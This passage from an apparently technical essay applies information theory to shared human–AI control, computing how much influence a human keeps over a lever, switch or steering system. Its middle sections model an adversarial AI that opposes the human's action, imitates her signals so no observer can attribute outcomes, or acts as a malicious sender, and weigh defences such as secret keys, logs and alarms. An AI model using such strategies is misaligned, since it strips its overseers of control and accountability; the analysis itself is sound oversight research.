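| 80% | 0.278 | 0.3 | 0.022 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The first few matches require very little correlation. When the agents' actions match 55 per cent of the time, the lever's gain is about seven times the correlation. At 100 per cent, it is only half the correlation. On the agreement channel, that is too much coordination, because "nothing happens" never occurs and the outcome carries less information than it would if the agents ignored each other. This fits a remark in the 2012 paper that the excess was even larger when the agents stayed below capacity.

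Noorzad, Effros and Langberg (2015) give the general reason in *On the Cost and Benefit of Cooperation (Extended Version)*. They start from an independent arrangement and replace a small share λ of it with a correlated one. At first, the information in the outcome rises in proportion to λ, while the correlation rises more slowly because its slope is zero at λ = 0. The gain in information can therefore be any number of times larger than the correlation if λ is small enough.

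Their 2015 theorem applied this to every channel whose joint capacity exceeds its total capacity. *The Unbounded Benefit of Encoder Cooperation for the k-user MAC* (2016), by the same three authors, adds the condition that the correlated arrangement use only pairs of actions that the best independent arrangement also uses. If it includes an action that the independent agents never took, the correlation can rise in proportion to λ from the start, and the argument no longer works. The 2016 paper gives the two-option agreement channel, which it calls the binary erasure channel, as an example that meets the condition. The lever also meets it, because its best independent arrangement uses all four pairs.

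### What the human and the AI tell each other

Correlation measures how closely two actions depend on each other. The agents usually have to communicate to create it, and the amount of communication can be much larger than the amount of correlation it produces. How much they need to communicate depends on what each agent knows, which the designers of a human–AI system can partly decide.

In 1983 Frans Willems studied two senders who can talk to each other before they transmit, an arrangement that he called conferencing. Let the human send the AI up to c_A bits per round, and let the AI send her up to c_B. Noorzad and colleagues restate the region that Willems found:

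R_A ≤ I(A;R|B,U) + c_A

R_B ≤ I(B;R|A,U) + c_B

R_A + R_B ≤ I(A,B;R|U) + c_A + c_B

R_A + R_B ≤ I(A,B;R)

Here U stands for the part of their plans that the two agents have shared, and given U they act independently. In a single exchange before the run, each agent shares part of its message with the other, and they then transmit the shared parts together. Further discussion doesn't enlarge the region.

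U plays the same role as the bell, so I(A,B;R|U) can't exceed the total capacity. The third condition then implies that talking raises the total by at most c_A + c_B, a bound that *On the Power of Cooperation* (2014) also states. Unlike the bell, U consists of things the agents wanted to convey, so an observer who learns U from the outcome learns something about their decisions.

The direction of the link determines who can gain. What the human tells the AI raises the limit on her own rate, since the AI then helps to carry out her plan. What the AI tells her raises the limit on its rate. On the lever, if only she can send messages and the AI does nothing except assist her, she can reach these rates:

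| Bits per round she sends to the AI | Her best rate on the lever |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 |
| 0.28 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1 |

Each bit she sends adds a full bit to her rate, up to about 0.28 bits per round. After that, each bit adds less. Sending one bit every ten rounds raises her rate by almost a third.

If the link is reversed, so that she carries out the AI's instructions, the same figures apply to the AI's rate. A system that displays recommendations and a system that accepts instructions can have the same joint capacity and bandwidth between human and machine, but give the influence to different parties. A designer who reports only that coordination improved the total omits which party has the influence.

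No link between the human and the AI can raise the switch's total capacity, because it already equals the joint capacity of 1 bit. A warning from the AI can still help the human, because once she knows what the AI will do, she can set the light as she wishes. The capacity region doesn't include this benefit because it is defined on the assumption that an observer can work out the AI's sequence afterward.

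In 1985, Willems and Edward van der Meulen studied a different arrangement, in which one sender observes the signals that the other transmits. *Every Bit Counts* (2021) lists it among the standard models under the name "cribbing". The human doesn't have to send the AI any messages, because the AI watches what she does. If the AI sees each of her pushes just before making its own, it can follow her perfectly, and she has a full bit on the lever.

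The human can still have about 0.77 bits per round if she plans ahead, even when the AI sees each of her pushes only after the round is over. The two divide the run into long blocks, each with a schedule of pushes that both know. The AI follows the schedule, while the human departs from it in about 23 per cent of the rounds. Because the AI sees all her pushes, it can read the next block's schedule from the pattern of departures. The pushes match in the other 77 per cent of the rounds, which gives an observer just enough information to recover all her choices by working backward from the last block. Software that encodes her decisions in advance could do this, though a person driving a car couldn't do it by hand.

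If the human sends the AI messages over a link, she decides what to reveal but has to know part of her plan beforehand. If the AI watches her instead, it sees every action, including those she would rather keep to herself, and how much this helps depends on how quickly the AI can react.

### A coordinator that knows both plans

When two agents talk directly, the total they can send rises by no more than the number of bits they exchange. A third party can raise it by much more. *On the Power of Cooperation* introduces a cooperation facilitator, a node that sees both senders' messages before they transmit and sends each a short instruction. In a warehouse, for instance, a scheduling program might receive the planned routes of a human driver and a robot, and tell one of them to wait.

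The paper constructs a channel on which a short instruction from a facilitator greatly increases how much the two senders can communicate. Each sender has 2ᵐ actions, and a large table marks each pair of actions as good or bad. A good pair shows the receiver both actions, while a bad pair produces only an error symbol. Nearly all pairs are bad in any sufficiently large part of the table, so independent senders can't avoid errors. But when any row is divided into short blocks, every block contains at least one good pair. The first sender can therefore use any action, while the second chooses only a block. The facilitator, which knows both choices, tells the second sender which action in the block to take. No errors occur, and the total is close to 2m bits, compared with at most about 1.24m for independent senders when m is large. The instruction needs only slightly more than log₂ m bits.

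Such extreme channels are artificial, but a facilitator also helps with the lever. If it knows both plans, it can bring the share of matched pushes to 55 per cent by sending the two agents a combined 0.007 bits of instructions per round. This raises the total by 0.05 bits, whereas the human and the AI could gain at most 0.007 bits by using the same 0.007 bits to talk to each other. The facilitator does better because it can choose, from many acceptable versions of their plans, a pair that fit together, which neither agent can do without knowing the other's plan.

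The steering rack works the same way. If the driver and the motor each have a power of 3, and their pushes have correlation ρ, the total is

½ log₂(1 + 3 + 3 + 2ρ·3)

This is 1.40 bits for independent pushes and 1.85 bits if both always push together. A correlation of 0.1 takes 0.007 bits and adds 0.06 bits. Noorzad and colleagues prove that when the instruction rate is small, the gain on such a channel is at least proportional to the square root of that rate. In their 2016 paper, they find a similar gain when one sender's rate is weighted more heavily than the other's, so a designer who cares mainly about the human's influence can direct the benefit to the human.

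To produce these gains, the facilitator must first learn the senders' plans. *Negligible Cooperation* (2019) notes that if each sender can give it at most C_in bits per round, and the senders need only a low average error rate, the total can rise by at most 2C_in. The reports to the facilitator therefore can't be tiny, even though its instructions can be. If the human can't say in advance what she intends to do, or doesn't want a third system to know, most of the advantage disappears.

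The effect of the facilitator's help also depends on the standard of reliability. Engineers usually require a low probability of error on average over all the messages a sender might choose. A stricter standard requires it for every message, including the rare ones. According to Noorzad, Effros and Langberg (2018), in *Can Negligible Cooperation Increase Capacity?*, the total capacity changes smoothly under the average standard as the facilitator's help shrinks to nothing, but under the strict standard it jumps on some channels as soon as there is any help. An emergency stop is a message that a person rarely sends but that must get through, so the strict standard may suit it better.

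*Every Bit Counts* shows that a facilitator that sends a single bit over a run of n rounds can raise the two senders' combined total by order √n bits, or order 1/√n bits per round. The gain per round shrinks as the run gets longer, so capacity, which is defined for unlimited runs, doesn't reflect it. But people and machines often share a task for only a few hundred steps, and over a run that short, a single well-chosen instruction can add many times its own length to the total.

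## What the human keeps when the AI does not cooperate

Every point in a capacity region depends on an agreement about which sequences each agent may use and at what rate. An AI can break this agreement without changing the region, for instance by pushing a steering rack too unpredictably for the observer to decode. The region therefore gives no lower limit on how much control the human keeps.

A lower limit has to hold for every policy the AI could follow. Suppose the AI can't see her action when it chooses its own, and let q(b) be the frequencies of its actions. Her guaranteed share is her unknown-action influence under the worst of these policies:

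G = min over q(b) of max over p(a) of I(A;R)

### Why it doesn't matter who commits first

In this formula the human moves last, choosing her best reply after the AI settles on its frequencies. A cautious analyst would prefer the opposite order, in which the human commits to p(a) and the AI then picks the policy that hurts her most. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the value under this order can't exceed G. The two values are equal because of the way mutual information depends on each agent's frequencies.

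For a fixed AI policy, I(A;R) is concave in her frequencies. It equals H(R) − H(R|A), where the second term is a plain average over her actions, and the entropy of a mixture is never below the average entropy of its parts. For fixed frequencies of hers, I(A;R) is convex in the AI's. To see this, let the AI toss a hidden coin T in each round to choose between two policies. Since her action is independent of the coin,

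I(A;R) ≤ I(A;R,T) = I(A;R|T)

The right-hand side is the average of what the human would keep under each of the two policies, so when the AI hides the coin, she keeps at most that average.

By the minimax theorem of game theory, the order of moves makes no difference for a function of this kind. The human has a policy p* that guarantees her at least G whatever the AI does, and the AI has a policy q* that holds her to at most G whatever she does. G is also easier to compute than the total capacity, because every local minimum over the AI's policies is a global minimum.

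### The guaranteed share on the example channels

The human is guaranteed 1 bit with the two lamps, because the AI cannot affect her lamp, but she is guaranteed nothing with the switch, because the AI can choose its moves at random.

If the AI pushes the lever right with probability q, the lever ends up on the right with probability q/2 when the human pushes left and (1 + q)/2 when she pushes right. Her push always shifts the probability by one half, but a shift from 1/4 to 3/4 (q = 1/2) is less informative than one from 0 to 1/2 (q = 0). Her capacity is convex in q and is the same at q and 1 − q, so it is lowest at q = 1/2, where it is 1 − h(1/4) ≈ 0.19 bits.

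For the agreement channel, suppose she picks each of the n options equally often. The two then match in one round out of n, whatever the AI does, and the outcome reveals her pick. In the other rounds an observer has at most log₂ n bits of uncertainty about it. Therefore

I(A;R) ≥ log₂ n − (1 − 1/n) log₂ n = (log₂ n)/n

If the AI also picks uniformly, she can do no better than this figure, because the channel then shows her pick in a random 1/n of the rounds and nothing in the rest. The guarantee is 0.5 bits for two options, peaks at 0.53 bits for three, and falls to 0.07 bits for a hundred.

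### An AI that sees her action first

An AI that sees the human's push can choose its own in response, so q(b) becomes q(b|a). If it always pushes against her, a coin flip decides every position of the lever and she has no influence. If it opposes her in nine rounds out of ten, she keeps only 0.007 bits per round.

We can test other channels by finding, for each of her actions, all the outcome distributions that the AI can produce by mixing its own actions. If the AI can produce some distribution whatever she does, an AI that sees her action can produce it every time, and her influence is zero. On the lever, the AI can set the chance of "right" anywhere from 0 to 1/2 if she pushes left, and anywhere from 1/2 to 1 if she pushes right. The two ranges share only the value 1/2, so the AI can remove her influence by setting the chance to 1/2 whichever way she pushes.

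The table sets these figures, in bits, beside those for an idle AI and a following one.

| Channel | Idle AI | Following AI | Guaranteed share, AI can't see her action | AI sees her action and opposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lamps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Switch | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lever | 0.32 | 1 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Agreement channel, n = 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Agreement channel, n = 100 | 1 | 6.64 | 0.07 | 0 |

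On the lever and the agreement channel, the same knowledge that lets the AI help the human most also lets it leave her with nothing. If she hid her push on the lever until the AI had committed to its own, she would get at most 0.32 bits, but at least 0.19 bits whatever the AI did.

### Imitation

So far the AI has followed fixed frequencies. In the arbitrarily varying channel, a harsher model from information theory, an opponent can change the channel's behaviour at every use. If the human is the sender and the AI's action is the changing state, this model describes an AI that can play any sequence of actions. *Capacity Results for Arbitrarily Varying Wiretap Channels* (2012) states the sender's capacity in terms of all mixtures of the opponent's options, and for the human this is again the guaranteed share. The result requires a random code, which means the human and the observer share a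 secret key.

Suppose she wants to convey a yes or no through 100 pushes on the lever, and she and the observer share a secret list of 100 random directions. She follows the list for yes and pushes the opposite way each time for no. The AI can't predict any entry, so whatever it does, each of its pushes has an even chance of matching hers, and the lever moves the way she pushed about three times in four. About 75 of the lever's moves will match the list if her answer is yes and about 25 if it is no, so the chance that the observer reads the wrong answer is below one in a million.

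Without the list, she might push left 100 times for yes and right 100 times for no. An AI that knows this code can play one of the same two sequences at random. Half the time it picks the one she didn't, and the lever then lands on each side about equally often. The observer would see the same thing if she had meant no and the AI had imitated yes.

Ahlswede had shown in the 1970s that an arbitrarily varying channel's capacity without a key is either the same as with one or zero. Imre Csiszár and Prakash Narayan found out which case applies in *The Capacity of the Arbitrarily Varying Channel Revisited*, published in 1988. The capacity is zero exactly when the channel is symmetrizable. For the human, this means that the AI has some rule U(b|a) for turning a fake human action into one of its own such that

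Σ U(b|a′) p(r|a,b) = Σ U(b|a) p(r|a′,b)

for all a, a′ and r, with the sums running over b. On the left she plays a and the AI fakes a′, while on the right they have traded places.

The lever meets this condition because it treats both senders alike, with p(r|a,b) = p(r|b,a). The AI therefore only has to play the fake action unchanged. The same argument applies to the switch and the agreement channel. It fails for the two lamps because the human's own lamp shows what she did.

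The attack works against any code. Suppose the human sends one of N equally likely messages, and the AI picks one at random and acts as the human would to send it. When the two messages differ, swapping them would leave the distribution of outcomes unchanged, so an observer can't do better than an even guess at which message is the human's. The chance of error is therefore at least ½(1 − 1/N), however long the run. This bound is a quarter for two messages and close to a half for many.

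An opponent also needs enough power to imitate the sender. *The Arbitrarily Varying Channel with Colored Gaussian Noise* (2019) finds that the sender can communicate without a key if the opponent has less power than this attack requires. On the steering rack, a motor with a power below 3 can't imitate a driver whose pushes have a power of 3. Csiszár and Narayan add that when the opponent's power is limited, the capacity without a key can lie strictly between zero and the capacity with one.

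### When either sender may be malicious

An observer may not know which of the two senders, if either, has stopped following the agreed scheme. Sangwan, Bakshi and colleagues studied this case in *Byzantine Multiple Access Channels* (2022). A "Byzantine" sender is a legitimate participant that may behave in any way. The observer has to recover the honest sender's message whatever the other sender does.

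With two senders, the region of rates that meet this demand is a rectangle. The length of each side is one sender's capacity against an arbitrarily varying partner. With secret keys, the lever's region is a square of 0.19 by 0.19 bits. At its outer corner, the two rates total 0.38 bits, compared with 0.5 for agents who trust each other. The square has no sloping edge, and so no forced trade-off, because neither agent can count on the part of the channel they would otherwise divide. Without keys, the region contains only the point where both rates are zero.

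A third sender can confuse the observer in a new way. Suppose a human shares a channel with two AIs, at most one of which is malicious. The observer may find one human message plausible if the first AI is malicious and a different one plausible if the second is. Sangwan and colleagues show that this ambiguity can stop the human from communicating even where neither AI could stop her by imitation alone. The human and the honest AI also face a trade-off again, because they have to divide whatever the malicious one leaves them.

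Guaranteed decoding is a severe demand, and their second paper relaxes it. There, Sangwan, Bakshi and colleagues (2023) let the observer name the culprit instead of decoding. A weaker demand still is that the observer either decodes correctly or raises an alarm without naming anyone. Each demand fails on a smaller set of channels than the one before:

| Channel | Decode the honest sender | Decode or name the culprit | Decode or raise an alarm |
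|---|---|---|---|
| Two lamps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lever | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement channel, n = 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Switch | No | No | Yes |

The 2023 paper explains the agreement channel with a simple code. In a run of N rounds, the human picks option 2 exactly once and the AI picks option 1 exactly once. The outcomes show how many times the two picked option 2 in total, which should be N. If the AI imitates the human's code, the total is 2. An honest AI would have contributed N − 1 by itself, so the AI must be the one that deviated. This code carries almost no information per round, but better codes achieve every pair of rates that two honest agents could achieve. The agents only need to use the options with slightly different frequencies, so that if one imitates the other, the outcomes show that it is not following its own code.

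The paper does not discuss the lever, but its test shows that the culprit can be identified in this case. Identification is impossible if the same outcomes could arise in three ways: the human sends one message while the AI attacks, the human sends another message while the AI attacks, or the AI is honest while the human attacks. The chance that the lever lands on the right is the average of the two pushes. For the first two cases to look alike, the AI has to copy exactly the message the human did not send. For the third to match them, a single attack by the human would have to give the same average whichever way the honest AI pushed, which is impossible.

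On the switch, an agent that plays at random makes the light random, and nobody can tell which agent is responsible. But it can't make the light carry a false message of its choice, so an alarm is still possible. Cai, Deppe and Sangwan (2026) describe how to raise one in *Communication with Adversarial Users*. The agents first send their messages as usual. In a short second phase, the human confirms hers while the AI holds an agreed action, and then they swap roles. The share of the run spent on these checks shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer, so honest agents lose nothing by them.

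### From decoding to control

These theorems concern someone who has to work out what the human meant, whereas the human already knows what she did. When an AI imitates her on the lever, an observer without a key can't recover her message, but each of her pushes still shifts the chance of "right" by one half. She has lost attribution, meaning that nobody can show from the lever's positions which agent was trying to produce them. This would matter to an auditor and to anyone who takes instructions from her through R.

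A guaranteed share of zero is more serious for the human. If the AI acts at random on the switch, or sees and opposes her action on the lever, the distribution of the outcome R is the same whatever she does, so no key or code can help.

If the AI can't see what she does, a log of its actions raises what an observer can count on from her guaranteed share to her known-action influence. *Arbitrarily Varying Wiretap Channel with State Sequence Known or Unknown* (2017) proves a condition under which the log lets her get through even to an observer facing an AI that knows her message: she needs two actions that no single action of the AI makes look alike. Left and right meet this condition on the lever, where an AI that always pushed against her would reveal her pushes through its own. No pair meets it on the agreement channel with three or more options, because the AI can pick a third option and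 nothing happens whichever of the two she chose. The log only helps explain the outcomes afterwards and doesn't change them.

The AI policy that leaves the human the fewest bits may also not be the worst for what she wants. If she wants the lever on the right, an AI that pushes at random lets her succeed three times in four, though it leaves her only 0.19 bits. An AI that always pushes left leaves her 0.32 bits, but she succeeds only half the time.

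Two further assumptions limit how far the coding theorems apply here. The theorems assume that the opponent chooses its sequence without learning from the run, but an AI that watches R might decode a short key along with the observer. The rates also describe very long runs. Cai and colleagues list adaptive opponents and short runs among the open problems.

### Outcomes the AI can't touch

If some part R₁ of the outcome depends only on the human's action, then p(r₁|a,b) = p(r₁|a), and since R contains R₁,

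I(A;R) ≥ I(A;R₁)

She therefore keeps at least the capacity of the channel from A to R₁, even if the AI sees everything she does. The same holds if she has several actions whose results the AI can't alter. R₁ has to be something she cares about, because the position of a disconnected joystick would also satisfy the inequality.

The guaranteed share also tells apart staircases with different override buttons, although their capacity regions are identical:

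| Staircase light | Guaranteed share, AI can't see her action | AI sees her action and opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| One switch each | 0 | 0 |
| Human also has a button that forces the light off | 0.32 | 0 |
| Human also has buttons that force it off and on | 1 | 1 |
| AI has both buttons instead | 0 | 0 |

Pressing the off button always turns the light off, but an AI that sees the human's choices can also keep it off when she doesn't press the button, and then pressing it makes no difference. To be sure of any influence over the outcome, she needs two different outcomes that she can bring about and the AI can't prevent.

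Extra actions don't necessarily increase what the human is guaranteed. For the touching carts in the corridor, the "stay" action raises her best rate but leaves her guaranteed share at 1 bit, because an AI that never moves blocks her way to the right. On the floating platform, with the thrusters' lines 26 degrees apart, she is guaranteed 0.32 bits even against an AI that sees each push before she makes it.

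## When the human and the AI care about different outcomes

So far the human and the AI have shared one outcome R, which both see in full. But a driver watches the road and feels the car turn, while a lane-keeping system measures its distance from the painted lines. Figures based on R are upper limits for both agents, and they include influence over things that an agent never notices or doesn't care about.

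*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, by Shah, Polani, Nemenman and Tiomkin, gives each agent its own receiver instead, on the grounds that each seeks to control only its own future. Let S be the part of the outcome that matters to the human and T the part that matters to the AI. The table of probabilities becomes p(s,t|a,b), an interference channel. The human's unknown-action influence becomes the maximum of I(A;S), so anything that T reveals about her action no longer counts.

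This can change the result even for the two lamps:

| What matters to the human | What matters to the AI | Human's best rate | AI's best rate | Most they can have together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lamps | Both lamps | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only the AI's lamp | Only the human's lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the lamps match | Only the AI's lamp | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, each agent holds the switch for a lamp that only the other cares about, so neither can affect the lamp it cares about. In the third row, an observer who works out the human's sequence from S can also deduce the AI's. S would then contain both sequences, but it carries only 1 bit per round, so the agents have to divide that bit.

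Someone who sees all of R can reconstruct both S and T, and so can decode everything that two separate observers could. The region for separate receivers therefore always lies inside the region for a shared one, but it can have a different shape. Suppose each agent has its own lamp and they also share a staircase light. With a shared receiver, each agent can send 2 bits alone but the two can send only 3 together, so they must trade off. If each cares only about its own lamp, both can send their full 1 bit at once, and the trade-off disappears because they were competing only over the staircase light, which matters to neither.

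### From coupled machines to an interference channel

The 2026 model applies to machines that move continuously and affect each other, such as two robot arms holding the same load. It begins by working out what would happen if nobody acted. It then calculates how much a small push at each moment would change each agent's outcome at the end of a fixed period. For a human and an AI, this gives

S = F_AA·A + F_AB·B + Z_A

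T = F_BB·B + F_BA·A + Z_B

Here A and B are whole sequences of pushes, and Z_A and Z_B are sensor noise. F_AA describes the human's effect on her own outcome, and F_AB describes the AI's effect on it. These are linear approximations, so they are most accurate for weak pushes.

The model treats the AI's pushes as extra noise for the human. If Q_B is the covariance of those pushes, which describes how the AI spreads its power among them, and N₀ is the covariance of the sensor noise, then the total noise in her outcome is

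N_A = N₀ + F_AB Q_B F_ABᵀ

If her own pushes have covariance Q_A, her influence is

½ log₂ det(N_A + F_AA Q_A F_AAᵀ) − ½ log₂ det(N_A)

Water-filling finds the Q_A that maximizes this within her power limit. The AI then does the same, treating the human's pushes as noise. They repeat these two steps until neither changes anything, at which point they have reached a Nash equilibrium.

Yu and colleagues used the same procedure to find the total capacity with a shared receiver. In that case, the only part of its influence that an agent can change is ½ log₂ det of the total spread of R, which is the same for both agents. Any change an agent makes to raise its own influence therefore also raises the total. With separate receivers, S and T have different spreads, so an agent can gain influence while the total falls.

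For example, suppose the human and the AI each stand on their own floating platform, and elastic ropes join the two. Each can push north–south and east–west with a total power of 6, and the noise has variance 1 in each direction. A push also moves the other platform in the same direction, with half the power. The agents begin with one direction each:

| Step | Human's power (N–S, E–W) | AI's power (N–S, E–W) | Human's bits | AI's bits |
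|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Human adjusts | 4.5, 1.5 | 0, 6 | 1.46 | 1.07 |
| AI adjusts | 4.5, 1.5 | 2.25, 3.75 | 1.12 | 1.21 |
| After many rounds | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1.14 | 1.14 |

Every adjustment helps the agent that makes it, yet both end up with about a fifth less influence than they started with. Both would recover the lost influence if each went back to one direction, but neither would gain by doing so alone.

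*The MIMO Iterative Waterfilling Algorithm* (Scutari, Palomar and Barbarossa, 2008) proves that this kind of game always has an equilibrium, and only one if the interference is low enough. On the platforms, the interference is low enough as long as a push has less power on the other platform than on the pusher's own. *Convergence of Iterative Water-Filling in Multi-User Non-Cooperative Power Control* (Wang, 2025) adds that under strong interference the repeated adjustments may never settle.

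Suppose the ropes instead passed on each push with twice its power. If both agents started by pushing north–south and adjusted at the same moment, both would switch to east–west, find it just as crowded, and keep switching back and forth forever. If they took turns, the first to move would switch to east–west, leaving the other alone on north–south, and they would settle at 1.40 bits each. The stronger coupling leads to a better equilibrium here because sharing a direction now causes too much interference to be worthwhile for either agent.

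### Two pendulums and a flock

The equilibrium gives an empowerment value for each agent in a given state. An agent in the 2026 model looks for the action that leads to a state with a higher value. An "egoistic" agent tries to raise its own empowerment, and an "altruistic" one tries to raise that of another agent it has been assigned. The model treats the other agents as random noise when it values a state and as motionless when it chooses an action. In the simulations, the other agents move and choose their own actions, so an agent can misjudge what they are about to do.

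In the first simulation, an elastic tendon connects the tips of two pendulums. Each agent controls the hinge of one pendulum and senses only that pendulum's angle. Because each agent has only this one number to influence, it does best to put all its power into the sequence of pushes that changes the angle most, whatever the other agent does. The equilibrium is therefore unique here, even when interference is strong.

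Shah and his co-authors varied the maximum torque of each agent and recorded which pendulums came within one radian of upright. With two egoistic agents, they found:

| Torque | Result |
|---|---|
| One agent much stronger | The stronger usually stands upright and holds the weaker back through the tendon |
| Similar, and high enough | Both can stand upright |
| Both below about 0.5 | Neither stands upright |

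When both agents stand upright, each has high empowerment, but generally less than a dominant agent has when the torques are very unequal. So the stronger agent can gain by dominating, even though a state that is good for both exists.

When the researchers made the right-hand agent altruistic, the left-hand one stood upright over a much wider range of torques, including some at which it could not stand when both agents were egoists. Giving the altruistic agent more torque widened the range further. If the left-hand agent represents a human and the right-hand one an AI, the AI's strength could hold the human back or support her, depending on whose empowerment the AI raises. But the altruistic agent in the simulation knew exactly which angle the other agent cared about, and an AI would have to learn what a person cares about.

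The second simulation has 125 agents that fly at constant speed and tend to align with their neighbours. Each can also turn on its own and senses only its own heading. When no agent acts to raise empowerment, the flock soon flies in one direction and the agents lose most of their individual influence. Egoistic agents, which each act to raise their own empowerment, keep more of that influence by splitting into two streams that fly in opposite directions. In a separate run with 100 agents, all but one act to raise the empowerment of a single leader. These 99 agents align with each other while the leader flies the opposite way, and the leader's empowerment rises.

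These results depend heavily on the sensor. The paper contrasts its flock with an earlier one by Charlesworth and Turner, whose agents saw their neighbours on a simple retina and tried to keep as many different future views open as possible. Those agents stayed together and flew in the same direction. The two studies also used different objectives, so the sensor may not account for the whole difference.

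### A thousand selfish agents

Capdepuy found in his thesis that agents who each pursue their own empowerment can do much worse than they could as a group. He placed 1,000 agents on a grid of 100 by 100 tiles. They moved one at a time, could not share a tile, and sensed only how crowded their surroundings were. Each selfish agent moved towards whichever sensor reading had given the most empowerment in the previous stage of the simulation.

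| Behaviour | Empowerment per agent, in bits |
|---|---|
| Random movement, no organisation | 0.40 |
| Each agent raises its own empowerment | 0.53 to 0.60 |
| One rule for all, evolved for collective empowerment | 1.38 |

The selfish agents achieved only 13 to 20 per cent of the evolved rule's improvement. Capdepuy explains that an agent moving to a better position may leave its neighbours in a worse one. In some runs the selfish agents packed into dense clusters where many could barely move. The evolved rule arranged agents in one long line that folded into stripes across the grid, leaving space on either side. A central search found that rule, so selfish agents might not keep to it.

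The agents lose influence differently here than on the platforms. Each move changes the state from which the neighbours have to act next. The agents never act at the same moment, so their actions don't add noise to one another's within a step. A calculation that covers a single step from a fixed starting state would therefore miss this loss.

But contact between agents can also help them. In an earlier experiment, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (*Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, 2007) put two agents on a small grid and varied their shapes and how much each could sense of the other's position. The agents gained empowerment only if they could collide and could sense something about each other. They did not know their starting positions, so collisions made the results of their moves easier to predict, as the obstacle on the ring of six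 tiles did. An analyst therefore has to find out what each agent can sense of the other, as well as how their actions combine.

### Interference that an observer can decode

The 2026 model treats all interference as noise. Scutari and colleagues explicitly make the same assumption because they want methods that need no coordination between the senders. But an observer who can decode the interference can remove it.

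Carleial (1975), in *A case where interference does not reduce capacity*, showed that two strongly interfering links can sometimes send as fast as if there were no interference at all. To see why, let each agent push along one line with a power of 3, with noise of variance 1. A push reaches the other agent's outcome with g times its power:

S = A + √g·B + Z_A

T = B + √g·A + Z_B

Either agent alone could send ½ log₂(1 + 3) = 1 bit. If each treats the other's pushes as noise, both have

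½ log₂(1 + 3 / (1 + 3g))

If the human's observer decodes the AI's pushes first, the human's own pushes count as noise during that step. The observer can follow an AI that sends its full bit if

½ log₂(1 + 3g / (1 + 3)) ≥ 1

When g is at least 4, the human's observer can remove the AI's effect and then read the human's pushes at a full bit. The AI's observer can likewise remove the human's effect and read the AI's pushes at a full bit.

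| g | Each agent's rate if interference is noise | Highest rate both can have at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 1 |

When g is 4, neither agent has to lose any influence to the other, because the interference channel's capacity region is a square, with no forced trade-off. The noise calculation overstates the loss, putting it at 85 per cent for each agent. Interference reduces the agents' influence most at moderate strength, where it is too strong to ignore but too weak to decode completely.

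The shared-receiver model is still useful when interference is strong. *On the Capacity of a General Multiple-Access Channel* (2012) notes that when each observer can decode every sender, the achievable rate pairs are those in the capacity regions of both observers' multiple-access channels. The analyst can compute one region for S and another for T, then take their intersection.

For weak interference, the exact capacity region is generally unknown. *Gaussian Interference Channel Capacity to Within One Bit* (Etkin, Tse and Wang, 2008) shows that a fairly simple scheme comes within one bit of it for each sender. Each sender splits its signal into a common part, which both receivers decode, and a private part, which only its own receiver decodes. It keeps the private part weak enough to reach the other receiver at about the strength of the ordinary noise. This guarantee is of little use for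 the pushes above, whose rates are at most one bit, but it matters for agents that each have many bits of influence.

The scheme also suggests designing the AI so that its large interventions follow a code the human's side can read, and any unreadable corrections are too small for her to notice above the bumps in the road.

### When the human can infer what the AI did

Carleial's result requires the human's observer to know which sequences the AI might use. People often don't know this about an AI. *On the Two-user Interference Channel with Lack of Knowledge* calls a receiver without this knowledge oblivious and examines how much capacity it loses.

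The loss depends heavily on the kind of actions the AI takes. Dytso, Tuninetti and Devroye (2015), in *Interference as Noise*, show that interference limited to discrete (separate) values can do about as little harm as interference the receiver decodes, even if the receiver doesn't know the code. Normally distributed interference generally harms a receiver that can't decode it.

For the same two agents with g = 12, the human keeps 0.06 bits if the AI's pushes are normally distributed and the observer doesn't know its code. If the AI instead pushes with the same strength every time, to the left or to the right, the human keeps more than 0.99 bits. These pushes shift her outcome by +6 or −6, while her own pushes and the noise together have a standard deviation of 2, so the observer can nearly always tell which way the AI pushed and subtract the shift. The 2026 model assumes normally distributed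 pushes, so it could greatly overestimate the harm from an AI that switches between a few distinct settings.

A person can best infer the AI's actions when they are few, distinct and strong enough to stand out. A cruise control that either holds a set speed or releases it is easy to read. Continuous small steering corrections are much harder to read because they blend with bumps in the road and the driver's own movements. An observer may also need many steps to decode a signal that is hidden in any single one, but a driver in a bend has to react within a second or so.

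Even perfect inference may not give the human the outcome she wants. In the example with shifts of 6, someone reading the record can subtract the AI's push and recover the human's, but the platform is still 6 units from where she would have put it. To cancel the shift physically, she would have to know it in advance and push back with a power of 36, and she has only 3. Decodable interference does her little harm if she uses the outcome to send instructions, but if she has to live with the outcome, the noise calculation may describe her situation better. That calculation also measures bits, though, rather than her distance from her goal.

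### Choosing between one receiver and two

A model with one shared receiver fits when a human and an AI are responsible for the same result, such as whether a company places a purchase order. It also fits when an auditor sees the whole state and wants to know what each of them did. If the human senses or values only part of the state, her figures should be based on that part, S, and the shared region gives only an upper limit on them.

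Before building the larger model, the analyst can check whether the AI's action changes p(s|a,b). If it doesn't, the AI can't interfere with the human's outcome, even if she interferes with the AI's. If it does, how to treat the AI's actions depends on who will interpret S and what they know. An observer with a log, a known code or a small set of visible AI actions may be able to remove the interference. If the observer has none of these, it is safer to count the AI's actions as noise.

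The human's guaranteed share depends only on p(s|a,b), so the choice of T does not affect it. T does matter for predicting which policy a self-interested AI will follow, and therefore where an equilibrium will lie. An analyst who is wrong about what the AI senses or values may predict the wrong equilibrium but will still calculate the guaranteed share correctly.

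## Repeated action, feedback and advice

A driver sees where the car went and corrects its course a moment later, so her actions depend on earlier outcomes. Ordinary mutual information can't separate her effect on the car's path from its effect on her. Suppose an AI has sole control of the steering and goes left or right at random in each round, while the driver turns a disconnected wheel whichever way the car last went. Over 100 rounds, the mutual information between her actions and the car's path is 99 bits, although nothing she does affects the car.

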